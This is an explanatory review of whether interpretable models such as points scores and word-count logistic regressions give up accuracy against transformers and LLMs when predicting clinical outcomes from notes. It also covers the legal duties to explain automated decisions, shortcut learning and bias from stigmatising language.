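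Publishing the equation for a logistic regression would therefore not meet the duty by itself. A hospital that telephones patients whose risk is above 25% could use the points score to tell the woman that a record of chest pain would have raised her risk from 18% to 35% and put her on the call list. Staff using the transformer could add chest pain to her note and run it again, but the result might depend on how they worded the addition. They would also need to be confident that their explanation reflected what the model did, so the faithfulness of post hoc explanations is a legal concern as well as a technical one.

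The right often will not apply. If a nurse reads the notes and makes her own decision, the decision is not solely automated, and missing one telephone call may not be a significant enough effect. But involving a person does not always prevent the right from applying. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it when deciding how to treat someone. For solely automated decisions based on health data, the GDPR also generally requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

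The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medical device rules cover software with a medical purpose, but they place much of it in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products. The regulator has said it plans to move more software into higher classes. UK data-protection law keeps a right to information about significant automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. It loosened restrictions on such decisions in general but kept tighter ones for health data. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but do not have to follow it.

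### The cost of complying with a black-box model

The developer of a points score with three named inputs can describe where each input comes from, why it matters and what happens when it is missing. A developer who fine-tunes another organisation's transformer has to explain the fine-tuning data and may also need details of the original training data from that organisation. Reviewers can check the points score against its published table, but they need tests to see how the transformer responds to different notes. If a patient asks for an explanation of their score, hospital staff can give one from the table without buying or validating another tool.

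Other requirements are much the same for a simple model and a neural network. Both need representative data, evidence that the model works on new patients, and monitoring after installation. When the software is a regulated device, a notified body or the FDA may require extensive evidence even for a short calculation. The legal advantage of a simple model is therefore greatest for a non-urgent score that can stay within the US exemption. The FDA regulates a sepsis alarm as a device whichever model it uses, so a developer with strong evidence that a neural network performs better has much less legal reason to choose the points score.

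## Why do some researchers reject black-box models for medical decisions?

Researchers who reject black-box models for medical decisions argue that explanations of these models are unreliable, that hidden flaws may harm patients, and that a simple model is often just as accurate. In the best-known case, asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia, and a hospital that relied on this pattern could have sent high-risk patients home. Clinical notes contain similar misleading patterns, but these are hard to find even in a linear model if it uses thousands of words. The evidence that simple models are as accurate comes mainly from structured data. Critics of this view reply that patients need accurate, well-tested models more than interpretable ones.

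### The case against explaining black boxes

Many post hoc explanation methods build a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin argues that the simpler model can't match the black box for every patient, because if it did, a hospital could use it instead of the black box. If it matches for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a clinician can't tell which patients those are.

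An imitation can also reach the right predictions for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

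This argument is weaker against explanations that claim less. For example, someone could delete "two falls this month" from a note and accurately report that the predicted risk fell by five percentage points. Rudin argues that such partial explanations often leave out too much. In one example, heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look almost the same on a single picture of a dog.

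*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one error may be unacceptable. Rudin adds that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal courts, needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. For a points score with three entries the figure is 3%, although each of those errors would probably change the result more.

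The case for using simple models in high-stakes decisions depends on their giving up little or no accuracy, because a less accurate model also makes harmful errors. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk model used in criminal justice.

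Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even someone who doubts that interpretable models can be as accurate could support this requirement, since it would let hospitals see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

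### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients with pneumonia. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

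The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew how to fix that, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that they couldn't see what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and been classified as low-risk, and nobody would have known. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could change the weight for asthma, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUROC.

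Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a more flexible kind of interpretable model:

z = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

This model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, replaces each fixed weight in logistic regression with a curve fⱼ and adds a term fᵢⱼ for each of a few selected pairs of features. People can inspect each curve as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again in one of these graphs, which an expert could delete or redraw. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too.

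The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern even though their models were readable, so people can miss a pattern even when a model makes it visible.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. Ordinary testing would not reveal this problem. The patients with asthma in the test data had also gone to intensive care, so predicting low risk for them would improve the model's score. The pattern would also improve its score in external validation if the second hospital treated asthma the same way.

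### Should testing come before explanation?

Some critics think demanding readable models gets medicine's priorities wrong. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium because trials show they work, without fully understanding how. These critics would address the asthma problem by stating exactly which decision a model is for, testing it on that decision, and using it for nothing else. They argue that choosing a less accurate model means accepting worse outcomes for some patients in return for a benefit that may not appear. They add that a readable model may do harm if people mistake its associations for causes and act on them.

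Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations but recommend rigorous internal and external validation rather than replacing the black box. They consider current explanation methods unlikely to create trust, transparency or protection from bias for decisions about individual patients, and they warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Ghassemi also worries that people trust an explainable system more even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

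Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers can use both testing and explanation. Every model needs testing, but if developers can read a model, they can discard it as implausible before they pay for a trial. The asthma case supports this argument, because a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home without the care they needed.

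Cinà and colleagues also think that explanations for individual patients work better with health records than with images. A clinician who sees that a model relied on a patient's glucose level can judge whether that makes sense, but a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Clinical notes fall between the two because some words, such as "glucose", are clear, while others are ambiguous. For example, "difficult" could describe a patient's behavior or veins that are hard to draw blood from.

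### Shortcuts in clinical notes

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the outcome in its training data but reveals little about the patient's health. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) train a transformer to suppress such signals, including templates, section headers, separators and repeated boilerplate. For example, if one ward looks after the sickest patients and uses a discharge template with its own heading, a model could treat that heading as a sign of danger. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that associations learned from templates and automatically imported data fail to carry over to other institutions or time periods. External validation is well suited to catching such associations.

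A clinician's suspicion is harder to classify as either real evidence or a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes models that picked up on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles and the chest tubes they had inserted to treat collapsed lungs. Clinical notes contain many similar clues, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", which revealed the surgical team's plan in the study by Cho and colleagues. A nurse's remark that she doubts a patient will cope at home is good evidence of risk, but a model that relies mostly on such remarks will miss the patients nobody has worried about yet.

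A model can still rely on shortcuts when researchers choose its features by hand. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, found that curated clinical variables could act as shortcuts when they were proxies for the label. In that study, concepts taken from doctors' notes helped because they were often less closely tied to how the researchers had assigned the labels.

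Notes also record what staff think of their patients. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that put the share between 42.8% and 59.1% across several types of note. The studies probably defined stigmatising language very differently, since their figures are so far apart. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* also found more stigmatising language in notes about Black patients, but those notes were also more likely to contain wording that respected the patients' preferences.

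Patients whose records contain stigmatising language may also receive worse care. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* reports that home nursing visits averaged 46 minutes for these patients and 70 minutes for others. Shorter visits are associated with a higher risk of hospitalisation, so stigmatising words might help a model predict readmission. If nurses used the model's readmission score to choose whom to telephone, these patients could get some extra attention, but a model trained to copy past treatment decisions would repeat the worse care.

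*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Each case had a neutral version and others with up to 21 stigmatising phrases, all with the same vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version "is insisting" on it in another. The stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive care, and one such sentence was enough to change decisions. Letting the models reason for longer helped a little, and having them rewrite the note neutrally first helped less.

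In some of the pairs, the two texts differ in content as well as tone. In one, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral text but "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the stigmatising text. A careful doctor might also respond to that difference. The models were also choosing treatments, so the experiment does not show how much the same phrases would change a risk score.

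### Looking for bias among thousands of words

In principle, a linear model makes these problems easier to find, since anyone can look up the weight on "demanding" or on a template heading. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression on nursing notes from hospitals in Boston and New York to predict whether a patient was Black or White. They then read the largest weights to find and delete the words that named a race.

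Models could still predict patients' race from the notes, with AUROCs of up to 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Some of the remaining clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, but others were harder to justify. "Bruising" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. In Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race only lowered the Boston AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73.

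Adam and colleagues then simulated treatment decisions that favoured White patients, using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half of the patients a made-up condition that called for treatment, then trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the condition and 54,432 words, none of which named a race. When the treatment rates of Black and White patients with the condition differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendation rates differed by 3 points, and when the treatment rates differed by 30 points, the recommendation rates differed by nearly 10.

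Readers could inspect every weight in that model, but they would have had to recognise that "husband" and thousands of other ordinary words together served as a proxy for race. Adam and colleagues doubt that people can do this. They showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes each, and the physicians guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. These notes are a limited basis for comparing physicians with the models, because the researchers had picked four that their model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The model did no better than the physicians on those ten notes.

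Repairing a word-based model is also harder than repairing the pneumonia model. Setting the weight on "asthma" to zero would leave "inhaler", "wheeze" and the names of asthma drugs, and retraining the model could shift the removed weight to those words. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict readmission, which had more than 4,000 terms. They showed what drove its predictions for three patients instead of examining every term's graph, and they concede that experts cannot carefully check all the terms in a model that large.

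A linear model's weights can help someone check for a bias they already suspect, which a transformer's weights don't allow. Comparing a model's errors and recommendations across groups of patients is a more effective way to find a bias that nobody suspects, and it works equally well on a black box.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin's premise about accuracy has some theory behind it. Very different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold:

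R = { f : L(f) ≤ t }

Here L(f) is the error of model f, and t is the largest error the developers will accept. The two earlier models with swapped weights on "falls" and "unsteady" would both be in the set.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of models that are accurate enough, is likely to include simple models. Suppose each model is a point, with similar models close together, and every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. Then every ball of radius δ that fits in the Rashomon set contains a simple model. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models that are accurate enough.

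According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument that a simple model can be about as accurate as a complex one requires that the outcome be noisy enough for many models to perform about equally well, and that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. Readmission is probably noisy enough, since it depends on much that happens after the patient leaves. Whether simple models can closely approximate complex ones on clinical notes is doubtful. A model that counts single words ignores word order, so it cannot closely approximate a transformer whose score depends on that order. This affects accuracy only if word order often carries information about the outcome. In the theory, a "simple" model can also be a lower-degree polynomial, which a nurse might find no easier to read.

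*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) aims to establish that a simple, accurate model exists before anyone spends time searching for it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running several different algorithms as a practical check. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

### What comparisons on structured data have found

Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) carried out the best-known comparison of machine learning with logistic regression. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, report that it found no AUROC benefit from machine learning across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. It could not compare calibration because 56 of the 71 studies had left it out. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine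 learning in oncology* describes the evidence as inconclusive and stresses the poor quality of the underlying studies.

Newer studies have mostly found similar results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review, covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a blocked artery reopened. Regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87). Machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 and a wider range, 0.65 to 0.98, probably because many of the datasets were small. These averages come from different groups of patients, and in studies that compared the methods directly, machine learning sometimes did slightly better. In a 2026 study of people with HIV, *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, logistic regression ranked patients slightly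 better than the alternatives.

Hu and colleagues attribute such results to clinical tables, which tend to be small and noisy, with a few well-chosen predictors whose effects are roughly linear. These conditions suit logistic regression. A random forest may need over 20 times as many patients with the outcome per predictor as logistic regression does.

With more patients and more features, the choice of method can matter more, as the AUROCs from Caruana and colleagues suggest:

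| Model | Pneumonia deaths (46 features) | Readmission (3,956 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Logistic regression scored about 0.03 lower than the best models at predicting readmission. The additive model matched the best models, but it had more than 4,000 terms.

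The question remains open for clinical notes, because Hu and colleagues limit their conclusions to data in tables and regard machine learning as clearly superior for text and images. They also distinguish traditional logistic regression, in which experts choose the predictors beforehand, from a machine-learning version that selects them from the data. A logistic regression that picks its words from thousands of candidates is the machine-learning version, so the good record of the traditional kind is little evidence of how well it performs.

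Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, and clinical notes are not in that form. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes the grammatical errors, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms in clinical notes, with examples such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture".

The strongest support for extending the claim to text comes from outside medicine. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and building better features. Its most accurate models were sparse. But people had to turn the tickets into meaningful features over repeated rounds. A hospital that wants a points score from its discharge summaries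 faces the same task, and the score won't reflect any fact its developers leave out.

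## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

A logistic regression on the words of clinical notes usually gives up little accuracy, and in some studies none. In the most careful recent comparison, which predicted deaths among cancer patients after they left hospital, language models had AUROCs about 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the regression's. Smaller studies have found large differences in both directions. These regressions typically have thousands of weights, so a person can see why one patient scored high but can't understand the whole model at once. The studies did not test points scores short enough to add up on paper, and it is still uncertain how much accuracy such simple models give up.

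### What a fair comparison requires

To measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up, researchers have to compare them with black-box models on the same patients, notes and outcome. Otherwise a difference in AUROC may come from the data. The best-known early result on neural networks and health records did not meet this condition. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) predicted deaths in hospital from the information available 24 hours after admission. Their neural networks had an AUROC of 0.95 at one US hospital and 0.93 at another, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a logistic regression.

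The regression used only four vital signs and 24 laboratory tests, while the networks could draw on tens of thousands of items per patient. Its lower accuracy may reflect having less data rather than the type of model. Only one of the two hospitals supplied notes, and the networks' AUROC was lower there. Rajkomar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the notes, because the hospitals' patients differed.

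El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in *Is Clinical Text Enough?* in which ClinicalBERT, a transformer from 2019, predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.714 and outperformed general-purpose BERT. Because both models are neural networks, this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a simple model would have given up.

Even on identical notes, a comparison can favour one model if developers tune it more carefully, train it on more patients, or try several versions of it and report the best.

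### Deaths after discharge among cancer patients

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair test in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They used discharge summaries from a Boston hospital to predict which patients with cancer would die within 90 days. The data include 14,164 records across 11 types of cancer, with 2,282 deaths (16%). They held out 5,666 of these records, including 912 deaths, and tested every method on them.

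Their most interpretable model was a logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts, trained separately for each cancer. The main language model was Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights that anyone can download. They gave it no labelled patients to learn from. They prompted it with the patient's discharge summary and an instruction to answer with one of two words, one meaning death within 90 days and the other survival. They computed the risk score from the probabilities of the two words, as in the yes-or-no method described earlier.

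Two other methods also used logistic regression, but with numbers from a neural network in place of word counts. One used embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The other used Qwen3-8B's hidden state, the list of numbers the model has calculated by the end of the prompt, just before it answers. Researchers call a simple classifier trained on a hidden state a probe, because they use it to test what information the hidden state contains.

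| Method | Labelled records used in training | Mean AUROC | Pooled difference from word counts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 264 to 1,733 per cancer | 0.831 | |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | None | 0.858 | +0.014 (0.003 to 0.025) |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 264 to 1,733 per cancer | 0.855 | +0.022 (0.012 to 0.032) |
| Probe of Qwen3-8B's hidden state | 8,126 across all cancers | 0.868 | +0.025 (0.015 to 0.035) |
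| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | None | 0.871 | Not reported |

The last two columns average over the cancers in different ways. The mean AUROC counts all 11 cancers equally, while the pooled difference gives more weight to cancers with more precise estimates. Qwen3-8B is therefore 0.027 ahead of word counts by mean AUROC but only 0.014 ahead by pooled difference. A difference of 0.014 means that, among 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, Qwen3-8B would correctly rank about 14 more pairs than word counts would.

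Even that small lead is uncertain. After Zhan and colleagues adjusted for their 12 planned secondary comparisons, the p-value for Qwen3-8B against word counts was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The probe's lead was clearly significant. The comparison between embeddings and word counts was exploratory, so they did not adjust it.

Some of the differences may come from how the researchers set up the models. They chose the penalty strength for the embedding regression by cross-validation, trying several values on parts of the training data, but used a fixed setting for the word-count regression. They also trained the probe on all the cancers together, which gave it more than four times as many records as the largest word-count model. Pooling the cancers might have helped the word-count models too. The setup may also have put Qwen3-8B at a disadvantage, because it received at most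 3,000 tokens of each summary, and between 37% and 66% of the summaries in each cancer group were longer than that.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. An earlier study used a short prompt that asked for the patient's survival outlook without explaining the two possible answers. With that prompt, Qwen3-8B had a mean AUROC of 0.828, slightly below that of the word-count model. A longer prompt that defined the answers and listed factors to consider, such as symptoms and response to treatment, raised Qwen3-8B's mean AUROC to 0.858.

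Adding past patients to the prompt lowered the mean AUROC, to 0.818 with five similar patients and their outcomes and to 0.809 with five random patients. With the similar patients, Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than the word counts. Its answers depended partly on how many of the five example patients had died, and less on the patient's own note. The share of similar patients who died predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, but the note alone is much more informative.

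An LLM and a word-count regression may also make different mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, combining their scores gave a mean AUROC of 0.866, higher than either model achieved alone.

### Good rankings with poor probabilities

Qwen3-8B ranked patients well but greatly overestimated how many would die. When a score of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of death, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, but 16% died. With the shorter prompt, it predicted death for 69%. The scores were also so extreme that Zhan and colleagues had to raise the threshold to at least 0.998 for every cancer to classify as many patients correctly as possible. Reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of death would be badly wrong.

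The Brier score measures how good predicted probabilities are by averaging the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 0.227, the word-count regression 0.148 and the embedding regression 0.118. Ignoring the notes and giving every patient the average death rate for their type of cancer would score about 0.13. Qwen3-8B's raw scores were worse than this baseline, and the word-count regression's were slightly worse.

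The regression's problem probably arises because the researchers gave the deaths as much total weight in training as the much more numerous survivals, which pushes all the predicted risks upwards. A developer who wanted accurate probabilities could easily leave out this weighting. With an LLM, a developer would have to convert the scores into risks by comparing them with the outcomes of past patients. A hospital can therefore use an LLM to rank patients without any labelled records, but it needs labelled records to tell a patient or a nurse what the risk is.

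Comparing these models by simple accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, would be misleading. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3-8B was right for 75.1% of patients and the word-count regression for 82.3%. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been right for 83.6%, but would have identified none of those who died.

Overprediction may also explain why LLMs did badly in El Khettari and colleagues' study of 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure in Paris. About 11% of these patients died within three months of leaving the hospital. The researchers gave the French notes to three LLMs with 4 to 7 billion weights and asked them to answer 1 if the patient would die and 0 otherwise. The best F-score for identifying deaths was 26%. Answering 1 for every patient would have scored about 20%, and one of the LLMs came close to doing that, predicting death for roughly nine in ten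 patients.

El Khettari and colleagues recorded only the LLMs' 0-or-1 answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the LLMs ranked the patients well. A classifier on embeddings from a French version of BERT did better, with F-scores up to 39.5% and AUROCs up to 0.758. El Khettari and colleagues did not try word counts.

### Do embeddings contain more than word counts?

The embedding regression in the cancer study adds up weighted features exactly as the word-count regression does, yet it ranked patients about as well as the LLM. Most of the extra accuracy therefore seems to come from how the neural network represents the text, and little from combining the features in a more complicated way. Unfortunately, that representation also makes the model unreadable.

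Word counts can outperform neural representations. Zhan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on embeddings from an older model, jina-embeddings-v2. Its mean AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.831 for word counts.

Levy and colleagues compared the two representations on a harder problem. They studied 4,584 veterans who died by suicide and 22,657 who were alive on the same dates. Each veteran who died was matched with about five living veterans at the same facility and with the same percentile on the REACH VET score, which the VA was already using. That score could therefore hardly separate the two groups, and a model could beat chance only by using information in the notes that the score did not capture. The highest AUROC from text alone was 0.644. It is low partly because of the matching, so it is not comparable to the 0.83 for deaths from cancer.

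The researchers divided the veterans into three levels of existing risk and used notes from three periods before the date of death, giving nine comparisons. In each, they compared embeddings from three transformers with word counts. The table shows the AUROCs for Clinical BigBird, which was most often the best transformer, and for the best transformer in each comparison.

| Existing risk | Period of notes | Word counts | BigBird | Best of three transformers |
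|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 days | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| Low | 90 days | 0.611 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Low | 270 days | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Moderate | 30 days | 0.546 | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| Moderate | 90 days | 0.616 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Moderate | 270 days | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| High | 30 days | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| High | 90 days | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| High | 270 days | 0.519 | 0.511 | 0.523 |

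The best of three transformers was ahead of word counts in seven of nine comparisons, level in one and behind in one. But picking the best after seeing the test results favors the transformers, because three models have more chances of a lucky result than one. A hospital has to choose its model beforehand. BigBird alone was ahead in five comparisons, level in one and behind in three, and Clinical Longformer was ahead in only four.

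Most of the gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. The standard errors of the AUROCs range from 0.015 to 0.035, and the largest gap is 0.047. Levy and colleagues did not report standard errors for the gaps. The results suggest that embeddings contain slightly more information about suicide than word counts do, at least for veterans whose existing risk score is low or moderate.

Adding 61 structured variables, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and use of services, raised the AUROCs by an average of about 16%, a much larger effect than the choice of representation had. The study's highest AUROC, 0.751, came from combining these variables with word counts from the last 30 days of notes for high-risk veterans.

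These results don't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up, because both sides of the comparison used gradient-boosted trees, which are hard to follow even when the features are words. A logistic regression on the same words might have done worse, or about as well.

### How many patients a model can learn from

A word-count regression has to learn the weight of every word from past patients. If only three people in the training data had notes that mentioned "cachexia", the severe wasting that can accompany advanced cancer, the regression can learn very little about that word. An LLM's pretraining data contain the word many times, in texts that connect it with dying. The LLM's advantage should therefore be largest when the regression is trained on few deaths.

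The cancer study partly bears this out. The table lists the cancers by the number of deaths in the word-count regression's training data.

| Cancer | Deaths in training data | Word counts, AUROC | Qwen3-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 420 | 0.832 | 0.825 |
| Pancreas | 228 | 0.808 | 0.839 |
| Liver | 155 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Prostate | 89 | 0.836 | 0.878 |
| Colorectal | 89 | 0.863 | 0.872 |
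| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 83 | 0.748 | 0.851 |
| Biliary tract | 64 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Breast | 61 | 0.909 | 0.928 |
| Bladder | 61 | 0.791 | 0.869 |
| Stomach | 61 | 0.822 | 0.876 |
| Brain | 59 | 0.837 | 0.798 |

Qwen3-8B's average lead was 0.005 in the three cancers with more than 150 deaths in training and 0.036 in the other eight. Brain cancer is an exception, with the fewest deaths in training but a result 0.039 better for the word counts. This may be due to chance, because the brain cancer test data contained only 39 deaths. The number of deaths also can't explain lymphoma's very large gap, because prostate and colorectal cancer had about as many.

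Supervised models that use a neural network's internal numbers also need labelled patients. In Zhan and colleagues' development data, the probe did worse than Qwen3-8B's own answers when trained on 100 or 250 records. It matched them at about 500 records and scored 0.014 higher at 4,470. For a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients, asking the LLM directly would have ranked patients slightly better than training a probe on it.

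A fine-tuned transformer can do worse than guessing when it has very few positive examples to learn from. In *Heterogeneity of diagnosis and documentation of post-COVID conditions in primary care*, Hendrix, Parikh and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise long COVID in primary care notes. Only 50 of the 5,000 notes that doctors had labelled described the condition. Boosted trees using TF-IDF word counts had an AUROC of 0.757, while a fine-tuned Clinical Longformer had 0.351, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

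The transformer could have scored below 0.5 by chance, because the test data probably contained about 10 positive notes and a few unusual cases could change the score a lot. Its interval runs from 0.206 to 0.506, and the word-count model's runs from 0.585 to 0.905. Two doctors who read the same notes agreed only moderately about which patients had long COVID, which would have limited any model, but the word-count model was still usable and the transformer was not.

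A fine-tuned language model can outperform models based on word counts even when the dataset is small. In *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success*, Floyd, Almeldien and colleagues (2025) used only 868 notes from patients with a broken shoulder to develop models that tell whether treatment had succeeded. Logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts had an AUROC of 0.80, boosted trees on the same counts had 0.84, and a fine-tuned Bio-ClinicalBERT had 0.87.

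This is one of the clearest cases of a transformer outperforming a readable model, and the study had less than a fifth as many notes as the long COVID study. But the transformer had hundreds of examples of each outcome, with 465 notes describing success and 403 describing failure. The number of examples of the rarer outcome seems to matter more than the total. The type of pretraining probably mattered too. Bio-ClinicalBERT's developers had pretrained it on clinical notes, and it did better than ordinary BERT (0.83) and BioBERT (0.81), neither of which outperformed the boosted trees.

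### When the note already contains the answer

Simple models do best when a few phrases in the notes are enough to determine the answer. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 2,800 notes from two Boston hospitals to identify patients whose clinicians had recorded a diagnosis of heart failure. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.968 with notes, diagnosis codes and medications, and 0.964 with the notes alone. A classifier that used embeddings from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, together with the codes and medications had an AUROC of 0.866.

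The regression's weights show why it did so well. The largest positive weights were for "congestive heart failure" and its abbreviation, "CHF". "CHF father", "CHF mother" and "no CHF" had negative weights, so a relative's illness or an explicit denial lowered the score. The researchers had chosen the phrases with doctors' help and by comparing how often each appeared in the notes of patients with and without the diagnosis code, and had then added negated versions. These phrases gave the word counts much of the context that a transformer would otherwise have to supply.

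Some of the weights would confuse a reader. For example, "with CHF" had a weight of +1.34 and "with congestive heart failure" had −0.60, although they mean the same thing. This is probably because, as described earlier, a regression can divide weight arbitrarily among overlapping phrases.

The RoBERTa result is a weak test of transformers because Sumsion and colleagues did not fine-tune the model. Their results support their argument that a complex model is not always necessary, but their task was to identify diagnoses that a clinician had already written down. Predicting whether a patient will die is much harder, and the regression's success does not carry over to it.

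The shoulder study also classified something already in the notes, since surgeons in training had labeled each note by reading it. In this study, though, no single phrase determined the label. A patient with some remaining stiffness who had gone back to work counted as a success, while one with moderate pain who needed another course of treatment counted as a failure. To tell these patients apart, a model has to relate several statements to each other, which word counts are less suited to do.

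A discharge summary may record weight loss, a spreading tumour and a patient who can no longer walk. Each of these raises the risk of death, and an interpretable model can count each as a word or phrase. But much of what decides a future outcome happens after the notes are written, which limits the accuracy of every model. This may be one reason that the accuracy gaps in the cancer study are small.

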